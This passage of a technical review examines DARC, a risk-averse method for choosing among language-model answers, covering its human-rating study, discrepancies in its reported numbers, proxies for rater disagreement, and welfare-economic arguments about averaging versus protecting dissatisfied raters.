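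Every other rule in the table also beat mean reranking in all three columns. Best-of-Poisson ignores spread, yet it gained 0.23 points of average rating, nearly as much as plain DARC's 0.28. DeAL, which uses a reward model to guide the choice of each next word, averaged 7.83 with a spread of 0.72, larger than mean reranking's. A rule can therefore gain about as much as plain DARC without reducing spread. DARC-ε's additional quarter of a point is harder to explain without a reduction in spread.

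The gain in average rating also depends on the language model. With one of the retrained versions of Llama from the automated tests, mean reranking averaged 8.17 and DARC-ε averaged 8.15, but DARC-ε narrowed the spread from 0.69 to 0.58 and raised the worst tenth from 7.20 to 7.60. This is closer to the usual effect of a cautious rule, which gives up a little average quality for fewer bad outcomes.

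### Gains on disputed prompts

Zou and colleagues write in a lay summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference where they presented DARC, that it helps "especially on prompts where user preferences are highly divided." They tested this by sorting prompts into fifths by how much raters disagreed about the baseline's answer. DARC-ε's gain in Tradeoff, the average rating minus about twice the spread, rose steadily from the fifth with the least disagreement to the fifth with the most.

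As in the automated tests, part of this increase comes from how the prompts were sorted. A single unusually low rating, even a fluke, can move a prompt into the top fifth and also make the baseline easier to beat.

In a separate analysis of average ratings, DARC-ε's answer won on 259 prompts, tied on 166 and lost on 75. Among the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, it won on 36, tied on 53 and lost on 11. A tie means the averages were exactly equal, so both rules probably selected the same answer on many of the tied prompts.

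In the main results, nearly three quarters of the total improvement came from less disputed prompts. On the most disputed fifth, the average rating rose by 0.72 points, from 7.62 to 8.34. The overall gain was 0.52, so the average gain on the other prompts must have been about 0.47. The gain on those prompts suggests that DARC-ε often found answers that were simply better.

### Which scores the rules used

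The main text describes a design that would isolate the effect of the selection rule. Several people rate every candidate, and the researchers divide the raters into two groups. Every rule chooses answers using the first group's ratings, and the second group's ratings are used to evaluate the chosen answers. Mean reranking and DARC would then use the same human ratings, so any difference in outcome would come from how each rule combines those ratings.

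Results in an appendix suggest a different procedure, in which a reward model supplied the scores for selection and people rated only the selected answers. The appendix reports tests of DARC-ε with several kinds of rewording, including ordinary rewordings scored by a reward model. In that test, DARC-ε's average rating was 8.08, its spread 0.55 and its worst tenth 7.62, exactly matching the headline results. If the headline version had selected answers by human ratings, it would almost certainly have picked some different answers and got slightly different numbers.

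Two other details fit this second account. In another appendix, the paper defines its selection statistics as a reward model's scores for rewordings. Its published examples also give five ratings for each selected answer, so if each answer had only five raters in total, as the protocol states, none were left to form a separate selection group.

The results are also easier to explain if a reward model overrated some answers. With a large selection group, mean reranking would choose the answer that people like best on average, so no other rule could do much better on average rating. A cautious rule can beat it if the selection group is tiny and its ratings are misleading, but that is a more complicated explanation, especially since nearly every alternative to mean reranking helped.

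The human study therefore most likely compared answers that had the highest average reward-model scores to answers whose scores were high but also stable under rewording. People preferred the stable ones. This result is useful to a developer who has a reward model but no panel of raters. It also adds to the automated experiments, where DARC-ε's answers scored slightly below the baseline's. The study doesn't show that a risk-averse rule beats an average when both use the same human ratings.

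### Three published examples

One example question in the paper is whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. The baseline's answer argued that the agency was unconstitutional and got ratings of 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε selected a calmer description of the agency's legal basis, and this answer got 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7.

The averages are 5.0 and 7.2, so mean reranking would also have selected the calmer answer if it had used these ratings. The same is true of the other two examples. DARC-ε's answer to a question about transposing matrices averaged 7.4 to the baseline's 6.0, and its answer to a request for song lyrics averaged 7.6 to the baseline's 4.6. Using the reward model's scores led to a bad choice in all three examples, but the average and risk-averse rules would agree if they used people's scores.

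The raters' comments also show that low ratings had different causes. In the matrix example, the raters differed in taste. One person found the baseline's long explanation repetitive and gave it a 3, while another liked its thoroughness and gave it an 8. In the lyrics example, the two 3s came from people who objected that the answer had invented a third verse and raised copyright concerns.

The firearms example is less clear. The rater who gave the baseline a 1 objected that it broke neutrality expectations for political content. The rater with the same rater number gave the calmer answer an 8 and wrote, "This is exactly how we want the model to handle sensitive political queries." That comment sounds more like someone applying a developer's policy than a user describing their own satisfaction. If each number refers to the same person throughout, only the rater who gave the baseline a 9 liked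 the calmer answer less.

### Numbers that don't match

The paper reports an average of 7.6 for the calmer firearms answer, but its ratings average 7.2. This error doesn't affect which answer is better, but other discrepancies matter more. The table compares printed values with those implied by other figures in the paper. "Disputed prompts" are the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement.

| Quantity | Printed value | Implied value |
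|---|---|---|
| DARC's Tradeoff, disputed prompts | 7.00 | 6.70 |
| DARC-ε's Tradeoff, disputed prompts | 7.34 | 7.04 |
| DARC-ε's gain in average rating, all prompts | 0.130 | 0.52 |
| DARC-ε's gain in average rating, disputed prompts | 0.347 | 0.72 |
| DARC-ε's gain in win rate, disputed prompts | 0.321 | 0.17 at most |

Both Tradeoff entries are 0.30 points higher than the formula gives, while the other Tradeoff entries in the main results match it. After correction, DARC-ε still has the best Tradeoff of the selection rules, but plain DARC falls below DARC-τ's 6.81.

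The difference between 0.130 and 0.52 is more serious. The 0.130 figure comes from an analysis that checks whether the results hold when ratings are converted into pairwise wins and losses. The analysis first subtracts the baseline's average raw rating from DARC-ε's, which should reproduce the gain in the main results. The paper selects disputed prompts in more than one way, which could explain part of the difference on those prompts but not the difference for all prompts.

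In the converted results, the paper reports an average gain in win rate of 0.321 for DARC-ε on the 100 disputed prompts, which is higher than is possible given its wins, ties and losses. A prompt's gain is the share of raters who prefer DARC-ε's answer, with ties counted as half, minus one half, so it can't exceed 0.5. DARC-ε won on 34 of the prompts, tied on 50 and lost on 16. Ties add nothing and losses lower the average, so the average gain can't be more than 0.17.

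The number of prompts is also unclear. According to the main text, the human study used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with one follow-up. But the wins, ties and losses add up to 500 prompts, as do the groups in another analysis of the ratings. Zou and colleagues also had people rate answers to AlpacaEval prompts, so they may have combined the two sets.

The number of prompts affects how much of a difference between rules could be due to chance. Suppose the difference between two rules' average ratings has a standard deviation of one point across prompts. The standard error of the overall difference would then be about 0.11 points with 80 prompts and 0.04 with 500. A gain of 0.52 would be convincing in either case, but a gain of 0.13 could easily be due to chance with 80 prompts.

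DARC-ε's score on its worst prompts is also surprisingly high, only 0.46 points below its overall average. With five raters and a spread of 0.55, an answer's average rating has a standard error of about 0.25. If all of DARC-ε's answers were equally good, chance alone would put the worst tenth about 0.43 points below the average. The reported figures therefore imply that quality differed very little between prompts. Even allowing for ratings that don't follow a perfect bell curve, this is hard to believe of prompts that include arithmetic, programming and lesson planning.

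These problems do not change the direction of the main result. Both versions of the gain favor DARC-ε, both are larger on disputed prompts, and DARC-ε wins more than three times as often as it loses. The size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of four. Checking the claim about the worst tenth requires the individual ratings.

### People rating consensus statements

An older study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to comparing the rules themselves. People in the UK formed groups of four or five, and each person wrote a short opinion on a political question. From these opinions, a language model wrote 16 candidate statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate, and a rule combined the predictions to select one statement.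 The participants then rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale.

Bakker and colleagues compared different ways of combining the predictions, including the average and rules that give more weight to the least satisfied person. They found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement within a group. This is the closest anyone has come to testing mean reranking against more cautious rules with human raters, and the result favors neither.

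The null result has at least two plausible explanations. The language model was meant to write statements that everyone could accept, so few candidates may have had both a high average score and a very unhappy dissenter. The rules also relied on predicted agreement, so a rule that focuses on the least satisfied person can pick the wrong person, particularly when the predictions for several people are close.

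The study handled unreliable raters better than the DARC study did. Participants rated every statement twice, in a different order each time, and the researchers kept only people whose two sets of ratings were reasonably consistent. In the evaluation data, 1,164 of 1,687 people passed. The test compares each person's ratings only with their own, so it doesn't exclude people for unusual opinions. However, it removes people whose views are unsettled as well as those who weren't paying attention.

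*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests methods designed to help the least satisfied participant. Its main measure is how unlikely the consensus statement is, according to a language model given one participant's opinion. This is calculated for each participant, and the worst result is the score. In an additional test, a language model judges the statements. Neither measure shows whether the least satisfied person would be happier with the statement.

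### An experiment that would isolate the rule

A decisive experiment would apply mean reranking and the risk-averse rules to the same human ratings, then have people who did not provide those ratings judge the selected answers. This could be done in four steps.

1. A language model writes eight answers to each of 500 prompts, and 20 people rate every answer.
2. Mean reranking, the worst-case rule and the entropic rule, with β fixed in advance, each select an answer using those ratings.
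3. The researchers set aside the prompts on which all the rules agree.
4. Another 20 people rate the competing answers to the remaining prompts without knowing which rule selected which.

The first step needs 80,000 ratings. The last is much cheaper. If two rules disagree on 100 prompts, comparing them takes only 4,000 more.

The third step matters because the rules may rarely choose different answers. When Zou and colleagues had people rate five candidates for each MT-Bench prompt, the most disputed candidate had an average variance of 0.65, so the entropic rule at β = 1 would lower its value by only about 0.3 points. The rule would usually change the choice only if another candidate was already within that margin. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a study of how people think groups should compromise, addresses the same problem by looking for cases where two rules for combining preferences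 favor different options.

The main outcomes should be the average rating and the share of individual ratings at or below some low score, such as 3. With 20 people choosing, mean reranking should usually have the highest average rating, so the experiment would measure how much a cautious rule lowers that average for each very low rating it prevents. In the earlier example of five raters, choosing C over A lowers the average by 0.2 points and spares one person in five an answer they would rate 2.

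If cautious rules help, repeating the selection with only five of the first 20 raters would show why. If the benefit appears with five raters but disappears with 20, it would come from avoiding the errors of a small sample. If cautious rules still prevent very low ratings with 20 raters, that would be evidence that they protect people with different tastes.

The researchers could also apply the rules to reward-model scores for reworded versions of the same answers. If the cautious rules raised the average human rating only when they used reward-model scores, DARC-ε's advantage would come from correcting the reward model's mistakes.

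Researchers should also publish every rating. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-analyzed a human evaluation of min-p, a method of choosing a language model's next word, and found that the original paper's analysis had left out a third of the scores in its data. That analysis compared min-p with one alternative, and the omitted scores were for a second.

A small version of the experiment might not need new raters. Zou and colleagues have five ratings for each of five candidate answers on prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. If the same five people rated all the candidates for a prompt, each rule could choose an answer using three people's ratings, and the other two people's ratings could be used to evaluate it. The analysis could be repeated for all ten ways of dividing the group. The results would be noisy, but every rule would use the same human ratings.

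## Measurements of disagreement: what the spread in the scores reflects

When DARC has no human ratings, it estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary across rewordings of an answer. This variation tracks human disagreement to some extent, but it also changes with formatting that people ignore and doesn't reflect some disputes about content. Human ratings are an imperfect guide too, because their spread includes each rater's own inconsistency as well as disagreement between raters.

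### Checking the proxy against five raters

Zou and colleagues tested the proxy on the answers that mean reranking had selected for 500 prompts. They compared the proxy with the standard deviation of five people's ratings of each answer. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means that both measures put the answers in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Some of this agreement may have other causes. For instance, long answers might both get less stable scores and divide raters more. The correlation fell to 0.41 after controlling for length and mean reward. The proxy still worked fairly well as a filter. The 100 prompts it ranked as most disputed included 64 of the 100 on which people disagreed most, while a random choice of 100 would include about 20.

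A standard deviation from five ratings has a typical error of about 35%, and this noise lowers any correlation with it. The proxy may therefore track the disagreement of a large panel better than these figures suggest. The reported statistics also don't fit together well. The 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.70, but 500 prompts would normally give about 0.59 to 0.70. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.31, but a rank correlation of 0.65 usually goes with a tau of about 0.47. Ties among the human standard deviations may partly explain the low tau.

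A bigger limitation is that the test compared answers to different prompts, while DARC has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Suppose political questions produce both unstable scores and divided raters, and arithmetic questions produce neither. The proxy would then correlate with human disagreement across prompts even if it couldn't identify the most divisive of 16 answers to one political question. Zou and colleagues could have tested the proxy within each prompt, because they had human ratings of five candidates per prompt.

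Zou and colleagues checked whether DARC-ε still helps when its proxy for human disagreement is inaccurate. They sorted the prompts into five groups by the difference between the proxy and the human standard deviation. DARC-ε's gain in Tradeoff, the average rating minus about twice the spread, was 0.85 points in the group with the closest match and 0.65 in the group with the worst. The smallest gain, 0.38, was in the second-worst group. The researchers interpret the gains in all five groups as a sign of robustness. The gains also suggest that much of the improvement doesn't depend on measuring human disagreement, as one would expect if DARC mainly avoids answers that the reward model overrates.

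The same analysis leaves unclear which proxy was tested. The average difference between the two measures was about 0.6 points, and the average human standard deviation was 0.67, so the proxy can't have averaged more than about 1.3. In the automated experiments on MT-Bench, the proxy averaged 6.5 for Llama's answers and 3.5 for Qwen's. The scores in the human check must therefore have come from another reward model or been on another scale. A different reward model could change the rank correlation, though a uniform change of scale wouldn't.

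### Two kinds of miss

One prompt is a riddle asking what position you are in if you overtake the second person in a race, and where that person is now. The selected answer correctly puts you second and the other runner third. All five raters gave it the same score, but the reward model's scores varied by 3.2 points across rewordings. Zou and colleagues attribute this variation to surface features such as headings, bullet points and polite phrases.

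The opposite error occurred on a probability question, where the raters' scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 but the proxy was zero. If 58% of people like blue, 45% like green and 22% like both, how many like neither? The answer included the correct figure for people who like at least one colour, 81%, but ended before subtracting it from 100%. The raters may have disagreed because some gave credit for the method and others wanted a result. The proxy was zero because rewording the truncated answer did not complete it.

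DARC would treat the riddle's answer as risky and the unfinished calculation as safe. If a pool contained a finished and an unfinished calculation with similar entropic values, DARC-ε could pick the unfinished one because its scores varied less.

Zou and colleagues argue that truncation and wrong answers are separate from differences in preference, and that developers should catch them with other checks. This is reasonable for the probability question, but their list of misses also includes a request to turn five famous artworks into interactive experiences for children. For that request, the human standard deviation was 1.0 and the proxy was 0.03. They attribute the disagreement to subjective judgments of quality, which is the kind of disagreement that is most important to detect when using a risk-averse rule.

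These cases show how the proxy can fail, but the printed numbers are too inconsistent to show how large its errors are. A table in the paper gives the riddle a proxy value of 1.195 and a human standard deviation of 0.033. Five whole-number ratings can't have a standard deviation of 0.033, since the smallest value above zero is 0.447. The same table lists a proxy value of 0.026 as an example of high disagreement and 0.187 as an example of low disagreement.

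### Rewordings aimed at length and flattery

To catch a reward model's bias towards length or flattery, Zou and colleagues tested targeted rewordings, which shorten the answer, simplify its formatting and remove flattery and needless apologies. They also tested a mix of four ordinary and four targeted rewordings.

Suppose an answer that flatters the user scores 8 in its original form and in every ordinary rewording, but 5 without the flattery. The original and eight ordinary rewordings give a standard deviation of zero and an entropic value of 8. If four of those rewordings are replaced with versions that remove the flattery, the scores are five 8s and four 5s, with a standard deviation of 1.6 and an entropic value of 5.75 at β = 1.

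The next table compares the three versions of the proxy on all prompts and on a stress test focused on these surface features. The last two columns show the share of the most disputed fifth of prompts that each version identified, converted from the paper's overlap figures.

| Rewordings | Correlation, all prompts | Correlation, stress test | Disputed prompts found, all | Disputed prompts found, stress test |
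|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.46 | 64% | 51% |
| Targeted | 0.61 | 0.54 | 61% | 59% |
| Mixture | **0.67** | **0.57** | **66%** | **63%** |

Controlling for length and mean reward again lowered the correlations for all prompts, to between 0.38 and 0.42. The mixture helped most on the stress test, where ordinary rewordings had done worst.

People's ratings of the selected answers changed in a similar way. On the stress test, the average rating on the worst tenth of prompts was 5.83 for mean reranking, 6.87 for DARC-ε with ordinary rewordings and 7.35 with the mixture. Across all prompts, the mixture raised the average rating on the worst tenth from 7.62 to 7.71 but lowered the overall average from 8.08 to 7.96.

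Targeted rewordings can also lead to penalties for features that people like. Some users value a detailed answer, so a lower score for the shortened version may correctly predict their reaction. The spread then shows how much the score depends on length, but someone still has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

### Automatic scores on disputed answers

Zou and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for the view that annotators disagree for systematic reasons. Later researchers have used many more ratings per answer to study one of the questions in its subtitle, whether models know when annotators disagree.

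For *Artificial Hivemind*, researchers had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and highest when the ratings are spread evenly across the scale.

The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models that scored each answer by how likely they were to generate it. All three kinds of score matched the human averages substantially less well on the most disputed answers, and the pairwise comparisons showed the same pattern.

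The method itself probably causes part of this drop. An answer can't be highly disputed if its average rating is close to 1 or 5, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages. Such answers are harder for any scorer to rank correctly, and the correlations also fell among answers that people rated about equally. The smallest disputed group had only 15 answers, 2% of the total. The study is good evidence that reward models rank disputed answers poorly, but weaker evidence that the disagreement itself is the cause.

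The study compares automatic scores with people's average ratings, so it also doesn't test DARC's proxy. The proxy depends on whether the spread of automatic scores matches the spread of human scores.

### People who disagree with themselves

The spread in a panel's ratings reflects both differences between people and each person's own inconsistency. To measure the inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. PRISM contains ratings of conversations with language models, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Both use a 100-point scale, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

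The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differ in meaning and deserve different ratings. On the other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a 100 and a 0 to two differently worded requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

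In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical prompt and answer scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them, as with a routine greeting, and 14 as judgments the rater formed on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. This classification depends on the researchers' reading of the content, since nobody asked the raters to explain their scores.

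Inconsistency can change the result of a vote. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so averaging won't remove it.

The limits of the scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can rarely give scores 15 points apart, so people who give high ratings will tend to look consistent. Random ratings also average about 50, which lowers the mean for any prompt that most people consider very harmful. In either case, removing inconsistent raters could remove people with moderate opinions along with careless ones.

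A developer can separate inconsistency from differences in taste by having people rate some answers twice. If a person's errors on the two occasions are independent and have the same variance, that variance is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. For example, if the ratings of an answer have a variance of 4 and the average squared difference is 3, inconsistency accounts for 1.5 of the variance and differences between people for 2.5. At β = 0.1, the entropic rule deducts about 0.2 points for the spread, more than a third of it for inconsistency.

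This method underestimates inconsistency if raters remember their first ratings. It also can't detect raters who interpret the question differently but consistently, like those in the earlier example who disagree about what "helpful" means.

### Reward models trained on the same data

Disagreement between reward models is easier to measure, because a developer can train several on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses ten reward models that are very similar by design. The researchers partly trained one small language model, Gemma-2B, on about 50,000 human preferences, then froze it and trained ten separate output layers on top of it. The ten reward models therefore used the same features of each answer and differed only in how they weighted them.

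Even so, the variance of their scores for an answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. That is a standard deviation of at least two points, and on the Bradley–Terry scale a two-point lead means about 88% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer also varied from scorer to scorer, so the scorers' results differed by more than a constant.

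Ten fully separate reward models might disagree more, since each could learn different features. But nine of the output layers were new and were trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their starting values. In that case, longer training would reduce it.

The researchers also tested whether this spread is useful for avoiding mistakes. They retrained GPT-2, an old and small language model, 80 times with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and another 80 times with that penalty multiplied by the variance of the scores. A larger reward model scored 29% of the first group below the original model, compared with 5% of the second.

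This suggests that the spread helps identify untrustworthy scores. However, multiplying the penalty by a variance of about 4 also makes it much stronger overall, so some of the benefit may come from changing the model less.

### Training a judge to predict the split

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict how people's preferences will divide. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models that act as judges. Such a judge usually names the better of two answers, but this one is trained to give a probability close to the share of people who would prefer the second.

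They tried two kinds of training data. The first had ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts, and the judge learned to write down the share of votes directly. The second had a single vote on each of 50,000 prompts. One vote doesn't reveal a share, but a suitable reward makes the judge learn it anyway. If the judge predicts p and the vote y is 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first, the reward is

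1 − (p − y)²

If a share q of people prefer the second answer, the average reward works out to

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The judge can affect only the last term, which is zero when p = q, so it does best by predicting the true split. If 70% of people prefer the second answer, predicting 70% scores 0.79 on average, predicting 100% scores 0.70, and predicting 50% scores 0.75. Statisticians call this scoring rule the Brier score.

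The single votes worked better than the sets of ten, probably because they covered ten times as many prompts. The next table shows results for judges based on Gemma-2-9B. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. The last column shows how often the judge and the majority preferred the same answer.

| Judge | Typical error in the share | Agreement with the majority |
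|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for its confidence | 35 points | 78% |
| Untrained, rescaled probabilities | 29 points | 81% |
| Trained on ten votes per prompt | 31 points | 83% |
| Trained on single votes | **28 points** | **87%** |

The rescaled version only adjusts how confident an untrained judge's probabilities are, yet it comes within about a point of the best result. An error of 28 percentage points is also large, and noise in the ten test votes can account for only about five of those points. A judge this inaccurate can often distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, but not an even split from a 70% majority.

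Li and colleagues also took the votes from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters, rather than from people. The judge therefore learned from one model's simulation of how people disagree. The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 comparisons rated by three human experts, and it agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But this tests whether the judge picks the right winner, not whether it correctly predicts how the votes split.

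Even so, a predicted share suits a risk-averse rule better than sensitivity to wording does, because the judge is trained to predict human disagreement and a developer can check a prediction of 20% by asking more people. A well-trained judge should also predict that nearly everyone will approve of the riddle's answer, however it is formatted, and that people will split over the unfinished calculation.

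One share per answer isn't enough, however. Suppose the judge compares each candidate with the same reference answer, and a user's score is 1 if they prefer the candidate and 0 if they don't. If a share p prefer the candidate, its entropic value is

V = −(1/β) ln(1 − p + p exp(−β))

This rises with p for every β, so the entropic rule always selects the same candidate as mean reranking. The rules can differ only if the judge predicts what share of people would give each rating, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10. The Brier score extends to this case, and a developer could then compute V directly from the predicted ratings. The grade probabilities that Wang, Zhang and Choi took from language-model judges have the right form, but they reflect the judge's own uncertainty and need not match the shares of people.

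### What each measure captures

The next table shows what each way of measuring spread picks up.

| Measure | Source of the spread | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several people rate an answer once | Differing tastes and personal inconsistency, mixed together | People unlike the raters |
| The same people rate it twice | Differing tastes and personal inconsistency, separately | Different readings of the question |
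| Several reward models score it | Differences between reward models | Errors that the models share |
| One reward model scores rewordings | Sensitivity to wording | Disputes about content |
| A judge predicts people's ratings | Differing tastes and personal inconsistency, plus the judge's errors | Groups missing from its training data |

A rule that treats sensitivity to wording as a difference in taste can reject an answer that everyone likes, as with the riddle. It can also select an answer that divides people if the reward model's scores for it are steady. The same penalty makes more sense when it is used only to guard against unreliable scores. A developer could then judge it by whether average ratings improve.

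The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in taste as measurement error. The penalty for disagreement then shrinks as ratings accumulate, even though the raters still disagree.

Inconsistent ratings cause the most trouble for a worst-case rule. Suppose everyone values an answer at 7 but gives ratings with a random error of one point. The lowest of five ratings will average about 5.8 and the lowest of 100 about 4.5, so the answer looks worse as more people rate it. It could then lose to an answer that everyone values at 6 and rates consistently, even though everyone prefers the first answer.

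Reward models can also agree even when people's tastes differ. In the earlier college-admissions example, ten reward models trained on the same customers' choices would probably all give higher scores to answers that omit the Pell Grant, so a risk-averse rule would not penalize the omission.

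## Arguments about whose ratings should count

When a risk-averse rule is meant to correct a reward model's errors, developers can test it by checking whether people prefer the answers it selects. That test isn't enough when the scores come from different people. A rating of 2 then reflects a person's dissatisfaction rather than chance, and a rule that gives it extra weight makes answers worse for others to make them better for that person. Whether this is fair is a moral question that economists and philosophers debated long before language models existed.

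### Pessimism as aversion to inequality

Economists use social welfare functions to compare distributions of income. One of them, the Kolm–Pollak function, adds up a term for each person:

W = −exp(−αy₁) − … − exp(−αyₙ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the incomes, and α, which is positive, measures aversion to inequality. To express W in units of income, economists look for the income e that would produce the same W if everyone had it. This requires n exp(−αe) to equal the sum of the exp(−αy) terms, so

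e = −(1/α) ln[average of exp(−αy)]

This is the entropic value, with incomes in place of ratings and α in place of β. Health economists often write it as the mean minus a penalty for inequality, which is the same as the entropic risk premium. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) uses this form.

In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) make α easier to interpret by asking how much one person can lose without lowering welfare if another, who started with the same income, gains without limit. As the gainer's income grows, that person's term in the welfare sum shrinks to zero, so the other person's term can at most double before welfare falls. The largest acceptable loss is therefore ln(2)/α.

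With two raters, the risk-averse rule would accept a loss of up to 6.9 points for one person at β = 0.1, and 0.69 points at β = 1, if the other person's rating could rise without limit. Rating scales have a maximum, so the real figures are smaller. If both people rate an answer 7 and a different answer would raise one rating to 10, the rule accepts a loss of up to 2.3 points for the other person at β = 0.1, and 0.67 at β = 1. The acceptable loss grows with the number of people who gain. If 99 of 100 raters gain, the acceptable loss for the remaining person can reach ln(100)/β, or 4.6 points at β = 1.

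Fleurbaey and Zambrano see a serious disadvantage in this function, because someone whose income is below ln(2)/α can lose all of it. They contrast it with the Atkinson function, which can protect a fixed fraction of income. For ratings, a fixed number of points seems easier to defend than a fixed fraction, because a rating scale's zero is arbitrary.

A bigger problem is that the welfare reading only works if one person's 4 means the same as another's. If a harsh grader rates everything three points lower than an equally satisfied colleague, the entropic rule at β = 1 gives the harsh grader 20 times as much weight. The welfare reading also doesn't apply to a reward model's scores for reworded answers, because no one is worse off when a paraphrase gets a low score.

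### The average, the worst-off and positions between

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the average. A rational person choosing between two arrangements, with an equal chance of ending up as any of the people affected, would maximize expected utility, which here is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, quotes Harsanyi's claim that this follows without any additional ethical assumptions. Applied to language-model answers, the argument implies that each group of users should count in proportion to its size, so a panel that overrepresents one country needs reweighting before its ratings are averaged.

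Harsanyi's argument is about utilities, however, and ratings may not be utilities. Many people would rather have an answer they rate 6 than a coin toss between answers they rate 10 and 2. If their utility for a rating of x is −exp(−βx), the answer with the highest expected utility also has the highest entropic value. Harsanyi's argument then supports the entropic rule, with β describing how much each person dislikes the risk of a bad answer. It doesn't support a further penalty for inequality between people.

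The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the principles for their society's institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or talents. Rawls argued that they would follow the maximin rule, judging each option by its worst outcome. They would therefore choose the difference principle and judge institutions by how well the worst-off person does under them. If two options tie, Rawls compares the second-worst-off person, and so on. Ranking the answers in the earlier table of five raters this way gives the order B, C, D, A, the same as the entropic rule at high β.

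MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies a similar principle to language models. It trains the model to do well for whichever group of raters has the lowest expected reward.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi used examples to argue against the principle. Someone who followed maximin would have to take a tedious, badly paid job in New York over an excellent one in Chicago, because flying to Chicago carries a tiny risk of death. In another example, there is enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the patient with cancer gets the drug. Similarly, if 999 people rate an answer 10 and one person rates it 6, the worst-case rule rejects it in favor of an answer that everyone rates 6.1.

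Rawls accepted implications of this kind. He thought that giving priority to whoever benefits most would treat the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource isn't using them as a means. If it were, he said, Rawls's principle would be worse, because it can sacrifice one person's vital need to another's trivial one.

Maximin is most plausible when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, but a developer with a panel of ratings can count how many people disliked an answer. Rawls also proposed his principle for a society's basic institutions, so using it to choose among answers about transposing matrices goes far beyond its original purpose.

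*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, a philosophical essay, finds the argument for maximin uncompelling but adds that simple addition is only one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximize. Another such function is the entropic value with a moderate β. It gives extra weight to dissatisfied people, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh their loss. The best objection to this middle position is that it doesn't determine β, so it doesn't settle which answer to show.

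### Minorities and vetoes

Advocates of risk-averse selection often say it protects minorities, and sometimes it does. Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. One prompt has candidate answers E and F, and another has G and H.

| Answer | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Mean | V at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 1 | **7.4** | 6.09 |
| F | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.78** |
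| G | 4 | 10 | **5.2** | 4.75 |
| H | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5.00** |

The entropic rule helps the minority when the choice is between E and F. It picks F, which the minority rates five points higher than E and the majority rates two points lower. But the same rule can also hurt the minority. Suppose G is a joke in a regional dialect, or a proof that only specialists can follow, which the minority loves and the majority finds mediocre. Mean reranking picks G, while the entropic rule picks H, which the minority rates five points lower than G and the majority rates one point higher.

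Over the two prompts, the minority gets 11 points in total under either rule, while the majority gets 13 from mean reranking and 12 from the entropic rule. The entropic rule protects panel members who give low ratings, whether they are few or many, so it does nothing for a minority that is missing from the panel. It helps a minority whose main problem is answers it strongly dislikes, but hurts one that mainly struggles because others don't like its favorite answers.

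A rule could instead calculate each group's average rating and protect the group with the lowest average. Zou and colleagues leave this kind of group-specific risk control to future work. Someone would have to define the groups, which is difficult. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may provide too little data to train on.

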